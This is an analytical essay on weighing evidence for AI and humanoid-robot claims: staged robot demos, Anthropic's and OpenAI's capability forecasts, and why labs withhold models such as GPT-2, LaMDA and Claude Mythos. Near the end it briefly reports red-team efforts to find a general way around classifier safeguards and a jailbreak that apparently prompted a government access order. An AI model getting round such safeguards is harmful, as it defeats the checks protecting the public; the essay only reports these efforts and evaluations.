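A company can choose which attempt to show, even when nobody is steering the robot. Suppose a robot folds a shirt successfully one time in ten, and the company films 20 attempts. The chance of at least one good take is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would almost certainly produce one too, so it is only about 1.1 times as likely to give the company a good take. An uncut video of five successes in a row would be far better evidence, because the more reliable robot would manage it 77% of the time and the less reliable one about once in 100,000.

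The company can also prepare the scene by using the same shirt, table and lighting as in training, so that the robot only has to repeat a routine. Musk himself complained in October that many rivals' demonstrations run scripts that would fail in the real world. A clip played at four times normal speed makes a four-minute job look like a one-minute job, which hides whether the robot is worth paying for.

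A video would be much stronger evidence if the company disclosed:

- whether a person controlled any part of the robot, and for how long
- how many attempts it made and how many failed
- the playback speed and any cuts
- whether the robot had practised with these objects in this room
- who chose the task, ideally a visitor on the day
- how long the robot ran before someone had to reset or repair it

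Musk said in October 2025 that a video of Optimus doing kung fu showed the robot under AI control, with no remote operator. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) lists this as the first verified proof of complex autonomous movement, but cites only Musk's statement as verification. Musk has promised another video by about 21 December, showing tasks that Tesla has not programmed in advance.

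### From a demonstration to a repeat order

What a maker and its customers do with a robot can be ranked roughly from weak to strong evidence that it does useful work:

1. **Demonstration.** The maker controls the task, the place and the editing.
2. **Use in the maker's own factory.** The robot has to work for longer than a video, but the maker can put up with losses for the sake of publicity or training.
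3. **Unpaid pilot.** Someone outside the company sees the failures, at little cost to either side.
4. **Paid contract.** The customer gives up money, although it may be paying to learn or to look modern.
5. **Repeat order.** The customer pays again after months of seeing what the robot can do.
6. **Work without a human standing by.** Nobody waits nearby or at a remote screen to rescue the robot, so the customer really saves labour.

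The last step is like removing the safety monitor from a robotaxi, and a company could reach it before getting a repeat order. An order from a shareholder is weaker evidence than the same order from a customer with no stake in the company.

| Company | Highest step with good evidence | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | Repeat order | GXO has had a paid contract since 2024 and is adding two warehouses | Robots at the new sites; rate of human intervention |
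| Figure | Pilot, probably paid | BMW confirmed months of work on real cars and brought in the next model | Price, number of robots and rate of intervention |
| Tesla | Own factory, barely | Musk says Optimus has done "some basic tasks" there | Regular useful work anywhere |
| 1X | Demonstration | Customers have ordered NEO, with remote staff as a fallback | Share of chores it does alone |
| Unitree | Demonstration | Thousands of sales, mainly to researchers | Customers who use its humanoids for labour |

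Unitree and 1X are low in the table because it ranks companies by the useful work their robots do unaided. In a ranking by sales, Unitree would be well ahead of Agility.

### Building the factory before the software works

Makers can reasonably defend starting production even if nobody can use the robots yet, because a new production line takes years to reach full speed. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and output depends on whichever one is hardest to get. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk expects production to be "agonizingly slow" at first and very fast later. If a company waited for finished software before building a factory, it would then have to wait for the factory to produce robots.

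Tesla also needs robots to finish the software. Customers' cars collect driving data for Tesla, but it has no comparable fleet of humanoids, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 1,000 a week, building them would take up the first 10 to 20 weeks of production.

This is a good argument for building early, but it means that a factory is poor evidence that the robots are nearly ready. Agility had already built a factory with capacity for up to 10,000 robots a year when it earned its $1.78 million. Electrek objects that Tesla made the same bet with its cars, where the hardware came long before the software. The bet is riskier with robots because customers could drive Tesla's cars themselves while they waited, whereas a humanoid that can't work has little other use in a factory. Early robots also go out of date quickly. Tesla stopped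 using its older versions, and Figure retired the model that had worked at BMW.

Production figures for 2027 will therefore need to separate robots that practise from robots that work for customers. EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives Musk's latest date for volume production. Tesla could meet that date and build 20,000 robots, but send all of them to the Academy to practise rather than to customers.

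## How have AI laboratories' own forecasts fared?

Outsiders can usually test AI laboratories' products as soon as they are released, but the laboratories' forecasts are harder to test because most don't specify a measurable result. Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive is the most ambitious of those that can be judged.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan and announced that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei had described such a system in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The system would match Nobel Prize winners, work alone for days or weeks, and use a computer as a remote worker does. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

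Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, turned this description into tests in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He reasoned that powerful AI should be able to:

- carry out AI research and development (R&D) with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote R&D work of any one company, in most scientific fields
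- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt proposed counting the forecast as failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

It isn't clear how confident Anthropic was. Its announcement said "we expect", but the document it sent to the White House said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei acknowledged in his essay that they might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

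On that assumption, powerful AI arriving on time would be strong evidence for Anthropic's judgement, because Anthropic would have given that outcome about eight times the probability that Greenblatt did (50 ÷ 6). If it didn't arrive on time, that would be only mild evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because Greenblatt would have given the actual outcome about twice the probability that Anthropic did (94 ÷ 50).

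Greenblatt knew of no forecasts from Anthropic for the months in between, apart from Amodei's about code, so he reconstructed some. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027. His milestones include how much AI speeds up research engineers. A speed-up of 2 means AI helps the company as much as if those engineers did everything, including meetings, twice as fast.

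| Date | Reconstructed milestone | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speed-up of 1.8; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | Greenblatt guessed 1.75 in April |
| June 2026 | Speed-up of almost 3; tasks of two weeks | In July, by Wiblin's account, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours |
| September 2026 | Speed-up of about 5; tasks of many months | OpenAI announced a system for research tasks of up to a few days |
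| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | In August, Anthropic rated none of its AI R&D work as fully autonomous |

AI had more or less reached the March milestone by April. Greenblatt estimates how long a task AI can handle inside a company by halving METR's time horizons. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, which gives an estimate of at least eight hours, or one working day.

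Anthropic's staff thought they were much further ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports a March poll answered by 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as without AI. If that estimate were correct, Anthropic would have passed the June milestone three months early.

Greenblatt did not believe that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed a speed-up of about 1.55 times across all staff, and wrote that a real figure of 4 would cut his median wait for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, also warned that calibrated answers are difficult to get from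 such surveys. Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4.

The evidence for the June and September milestones is weaker. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe research was going twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). In Greenblatt's rough formula, the research speed-up equals the staff speed-up to the power of 0.55, because faster staff still share the same computing power for experiments. Research would therefore go twice as fast once staff worked about 3.5 times as fast. If Anthropic's judgement and the formula are both about right, its staff as a whole had not reached a 3.5-fold speed-up, though its engineers may have.

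In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI R&D its models do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how the work was done, and had a separate Claude model rate the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

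The 26% could be far off because it comes from a company's model grading its own importance. The rating of zero for full autonomy is more believable because it does not support Anthropic's forecast.

To pass Greenblatt's first test by July 2027, Claude would have to go from leading a quarter of this work to doing nearly all of it without people in eleven months. That is conceivable, since the share it leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but the forecast will probably fail. Greenblatt expects the last few skills to be especially hard to automate. Even if AI were doing all the engineering by the end of 2026, he would think powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not. A deliberate slowdown could also make the result harder to interpret. Amodei has called for one, and Anthropic says its measurements would shift if laboratories coordinated on it.

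### Amodei's restatement in February 2026

Amodei gave Patel a softer version of the forecast, with roughly even odds of powerful AI within one to three years and 90% odds within ten. If the even odds cover the full three years and the probability is spread evenly over them, the chance of powerful AI before July 2027 would be about 24%, since 17 of the 36 months fall before then. That is half of what Greenblatt had assumed. The lower figure would also fit better with Amodei's reluctance to buy computing power for the faster timeline.

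Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast made only about two years ahead.

He expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years, because a computer can check whether code works. His remaining doubt, even over ten years, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

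### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

When the six months were up, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

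In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into a shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if it also included scripts that people ran once and threw away, but few listeners would have understood the forecast that way.

The forecast was much less accurate for the industry as a whole. When The Information asked Claude to grade it, Claude gave it an F and estimated from surveys that AI was writing 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is rough evidence, but the estimate is far below the forecast 90%.

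By January 2026, some engineers had stopped writing code by hand. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had written no code by hand for more than two months. Cherny is hardly a typical programmer, though. The first good company-wide figure came in June, when Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

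The true share was probably higher than 80%. Anthropic says that its count misses some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes lines that other software generated. It also says that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote 20% of that, they were writing 1.6 times (0.2 × 8) as much by hand as they had before AI took over most of the work, which is hard to believe. If they were writing the same amount as in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5%. Amodei's forecast had therefore come true at Anthropic, or nearly so, about eight months after his deadline.

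Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust, even on a simple factual question about his own company, but Greenblatt would believe specific figures in Anthropic's official documents. The June report supports that distinction. It explains that the leadership's "90% or more" included scripts and experimental code, and gives a lower figure for merged code.

### Why more code doesn't mean equally faster work

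Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on design, testing, reviews and meetings. If AI does 90% of the writing and this takes none of the engineer's time, the week's work still takes 73% as long as before, so the engineer is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code, the speed-up would be only slightly larger.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's staff reported something similar in the autumn of 2025. They estimated that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, when it was probably writing about half the merged code.

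The figures for spring 2026 are even further apart: eight times as much code, four times as much output by the staff's own estimate, and a speed-up of about 1.55 times by Greenblatt's. Some of the extra code has little value, since AI makes it easy to write things nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Other extra work is useful but would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would presumably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those fixes, so it gained much less than four years of progress.

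People also have to check what AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the dates were internal goals that might be quite wrong.

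OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had reported much the same definition in March, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have loosened the definition at the last moment.

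According to OpenAI's data, its research staff in mid-August were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day a person worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The data also show agents succeeding more often at tasks of various lengths.

On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months had still involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. A human intern needs supervision too, so these figures don't contradict OpenAI's claim, but they make it look much more modest than the term "automated researcher" suggests.

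I hesitate to call this forecast a qualified success because no outside body has graded it, and a forecast that something is "plausible" is very hard to prove wrong.

However, the announcement was more than promotion. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

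Many forecasts have underestimated progress, particularly in mathematics and coding. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took rapid progress seriously, gave an 8% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Amodei had given proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI would do, so that part of Anthropic's forecast came true on time.

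AI's coding ability also improved faster than careful outsiders expected. In November 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's trend and projected a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos reached 16 hours in April 2026. He had also forecast that AI would speed up research engineers by a factor of 1.75 by the end of 2026, and by April he estimated that it already had.

Greenblatt's reconstruction of Anthropic's view had AI completing huge, easily checked software projects, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, in October or November 2026, which was too late. By April, he thought AI could often do projects of this general kind. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

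Another forecaster, who had recently joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, the software engineering predictions seemed "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Committed sceptics made worse forecasts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2022 that no model trained on text, not even a future "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. Karpathy thought useful agents were a decade away, but abandoned that view after two months.

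Even Amodei has underestimated his own company's revenue growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, to between $9 billion and $10 billion. In February, he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. But annualized revenue was already $47 billion in May, while tenfold annual growth would have brought it to about $25 billion by the end of that month.

The laboratories' forecasts are harder to score on hacking, because neither Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI nor OpenAI's research goals included a specific hacking skill and a date. In its review, Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so people who had relied on that trend expected slower progress. Anthropic says Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use by selected organisations.

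People remember forecasts that failed badly, so these examples are not a random sample. They do suggest that sceptics went wrong mostly by predicting that AI would fail at a particular task, while laboratories went wrong by expecting that success at many tasks would quickly add up to doing a whole job.

### Did near and specific forecasts do better?

The two shorter-range forecasts have done somewhat better than the longer-range one. OpenAI says it met its eleven-month goal, and Amodei's six-month forecast came true, or nearly true, at Anthropic within about fourteen months. Powerful AI, which was forecast about two years ahead, will probably not arrive on time. But these are only three forecasts, and the third is not yet due.

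Near-term forecasts are also easier to make. A laboratory may already have an early version of the system it is predicting, and it controls part of the outcome. Anthropic could raise the share of its code that Claude writes by encouraging staff to use Claude for everything, just as Tesla can meet a production target by building robots it has no use for. Meeting such a forecast is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

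Relative to the time he allowed, Amodei's forecast about code was as far off as some forecasts about self-driving. He allowed six months and it took about fourteen, or 2.3 times as long. Urmson gave self-driving cars a little under five years to make a driving licence unnecessary for his son, and nearly twelve have passed, or about 2.5 times as long. But Amodei's forecast was off by months rather than years, so outsiders could correct for it almost at once.

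Software's advantages over cars help explain why some of the AI laboratories' forecasts came true early, while the prominent self-driving forecasts of 2015 to 2019 all failed or came true late. A laboratory can try a new model on thousands of tasks in a day and give a copy to every employee as soon as it works. A programmer can usually discard bad code and try again, whereas a car's mistake can kill someone. A model that fails a third of the time can still be very useful if its work is easy to check, but a robotaxi that failed that often could not carry passengers.

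The advantage shrinks for the abilities that powerful AI would need and current systems still lack. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice, and a large training run is too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Greenblatt notes that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them. Waymo took almost three years to go from its first driverless tests to a public service, and its cars still have trouble with freeway construction zones. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 depends on this harder kind of work, so its success with the intern is only modest evidence that it will meet the later date.

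## Does holding back a model show that it is powerful?

Outsiders can test a company's model once it is on sale, but before then they have little except the company's own account. Occasionally a company describes a model and says that it won't sell it. This doesn't by itself show that the model is extraordinary. Although companies normally want to sell what they build, a company can have other reasons for keeping a model back, and sometimes it gives up nothing by doing so.

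### Why a company might keep a model back

| Reason | What an observer should see next |
|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Outsiders confirm the dangerous skill, and the eventual release blocks that skill in particular |
| It is unreliable | A late or narrow release, and disappointed first users |
| The company lacks the computing power to serve it | High prices, waiting lists and usage caps, which ease as capacity grows |
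| Rivals might copy it | Access for vetted customers only, and blocks on bulk querying |
| Legal exposure | Release in some countries but not others |
| Publicity | Vague claims, few outside tests, and a quick release with little changed |
| A government order | Release soon after officials agree |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same model, and the company chooses which to mention. Danger is the most flattering, because it implies power. In an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an unreleased model is a big leap, and that 60% of companies holding back such a model would cite danger, compared with 30% of those holding back an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio is 2, so citing danger raises the probability to 33%. Later actions by the company and outside testers can change it much more.

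### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage a user typed in. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

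By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten, the full model scored 6.91 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so the last stage of the delay withheld very little extra power to deceive. The fear of misuse did have some basis, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

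The delay also lost OpenAI no sales, because it had no commercial product at the time. It was about to look for investors. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. An announcement like this one would have been attractive even if the danger was small, though that doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted publicity. In August two recent graduates of Brown University built a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing, which limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting.

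GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models, so people who took OpenAI's decision to hold it back as a sign of technical progress were right. Some people also expected a flood of machine-written fake news within the year, which did not happen.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google attracted less attention for holding back its chatbots, though it kept more hidden. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena. Human judges rated whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific, and Google averaged the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best existing chatbots. Google didn't release even a demonstration, citing safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but for over a year the public saw only examples that Google had picked. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

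When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many people concluded that Google had fallen far behind. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two creators of Google's chatbot Meena, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public release and left after Google resisted.

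Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It could move that fast only because it already had the language model LaMDA. Legal risk delayed the European Union launch until July 2023, because Ireland's data-protection regulator had raised concerns.

Google had been right to worry about reliability. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Early reviewers mostly preferred ChatGPT. Google had been hiding a real ability, but a much smaller one than Lemoine had claimed. The best evidence of that ability was in Google's research papers, which were already public in 2020.

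### What Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a fairly narrow claim of danger when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's policy on dangerous models did not require the decision, and the company judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, including the risk that it would help someone make new biological weapons.

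According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive security work, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It also described flaws that the model had found and that maintainers had since repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

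Willison, an independent developer, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. But Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who said it "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it.

### What outside testers found

Some outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier ones and significantly better at simulated attacks that take many steps. According to Epoch AI, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts at one simulation, which no other model had completed. But Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack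 well-defended systems.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate combines about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as Mythos on several tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those score comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score. Even so, Mythos was only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 on the central estimates.

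The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could mean Mythos was much better at finding flaws, or that Anthropic's credits had paid for much more searching. The security start-up AISLE said that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's claim is only moderate evidence that older models would have found them.

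Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and identifying which flaws mattered.

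### The attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic produced evidence that outsiders could check without using the model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the attack halved HAWK's key strength, took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers usually count key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Mythos also improved attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to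 800. Neither result threatened any system in use.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, pointed out that the model behind the attack was still unreleased. The result largely answered the sceptic Marcus had quoted, because cryptographers could check the mathematics themselves. However, Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and a researcher worked with the model. The result is also only indirect evidence about hacking, because finding a mathematical weakness in a scheme differs from finding a programmer's mistake.

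### Thousands of flaws, few recorded fixes

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's claims comes from the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks flaws in open-source software. By 2 November Anthropic was reporting 37,966 findings, but it had listed only 7,349 of them publicly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of those:

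| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Since early September Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its total but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck called the result "a staggering failure".

The ledger undercounts repairs, though. Maintainers often publish a flaw when they repair it, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own software.

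People also review flaws much more slowly than the model finds them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. A powerful model would produce a long queue of unrepaired flaws if maintainers were short of time, but so would a weak model that reported trivial ones. The length of the queue is therefore weak evidence of whether Mythos is powerful.

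The quality of the reports is better evidence. By November, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had assessed 34 of 45 new reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and left nine undecided. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings it has reviewed are real. Stenberg's results may not be comparable with that figure, because Anthropic had begun sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl. Still, a forecaster should not assume that most of the 37,966 findings are serious flaws.

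VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. This is weak evidence about Mythos's ability to build attacks, since Anthropic was using the model to help defenders. The ledger is more useful for judging claims about Project Glasswing's benefits, because it is good evidence that seven months of work had fixed much less open-source software than the headline totals might suggest.

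### Claude Fable 5 and the competing explanations

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the release with Anthropic's position, less than three months earlier, that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic's position had been similar only a week before the release. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced access for about 150 more organisations and wrote that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards needed for general release. It is hard to believe that Anthropic developed them in seven days. The statement is easier to reconcile with the release if it referred to safeguards that could block attackers without obstructing legitimate users, because Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately broad. Either way, anyone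 who inferred from the 2 June statement that release was months away would have been badly wrong.

The details of the release help show why Anthropic originally held the model back. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. If Anthropic had held the model back only for publicity, it would have had little reason to block the skill it had advertised and annoy paying customers.

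A shortage of computing power may also have been one reason Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. Once participants' credits ran out, the model cost them $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while Fable 5 cost $10. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and promised to restore it when capacity allowed. A shortage could explain why Mythos Preview had few users and a high price in April, but not why its terms restricted those users to cybersecurity.

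Anthropic also had reason to worry that rivals would copy Mythos. One of Fable 5's classifiers is designed to detect distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Limiting Mythos to vetted partners would have prevented much of that. Danger is still the best explanation for the way Anthropic restricted Mythos, but the other two explanations may have made the decision easier.

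### When the government limits access

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, wherever they were (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, and restored access on 1 July.

The order was some evidence that Fable 5's safeguards had a weakness, but almost none that the model was more capable than Anthropic had said. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the order had apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. It did not follow formal tests or an agreed threshold. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the technical facts contested and also blamed personality conflicts. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. An observer who saw only that the models had disappeared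 might still have inferred that someone had discovered a frightening new ability.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer case, because OpenAI said why it held the model back. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the company evidently had not thought the model too dangerous to sell. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government reportedly cleared a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July.

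The government's request for limits could be evidence that a model is powerful if officials made such requests only when a model passed a known test. But the Trump administration has not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues that OpenAI would have taken note of how Anthropic was treated two weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI might have accepted limits on a fairly ordinary model. Since June 2026, forecasters have had to find out who wanted a release limited before treating the limits as the company's own judgement.

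### Better models than the public can use

The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing better exists than the products on sale. In several well-known cases, the public waited months for a model that already existed:

| Model | Company had it by | Public could use it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| LaMDA, as Bard | May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 months |
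| First version of Claude | Summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Mythos class, as Fable 5 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15 weeks |

These cases are famous partly because of the delays, so the typical gap is probably shorter. In two of them, the company also released a different version from the one it had first. Bard used a lighter version of LaMDA, and Fable 5 was a later model than Mythos Preview.

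Even a gap of 15 weeks matters when progress is fast. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, they grow about 1.8-fold in 15 weeks. If the best public model could handle 16-hour tasks, a laboratory 15 weeks ahead might have one that could handle roughly 29-hour tasks.

A company may have a better model for some time before outsiders know it exists. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first held a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. A forecaster who judged Anthropic in March by its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have underestimated what the company already had.

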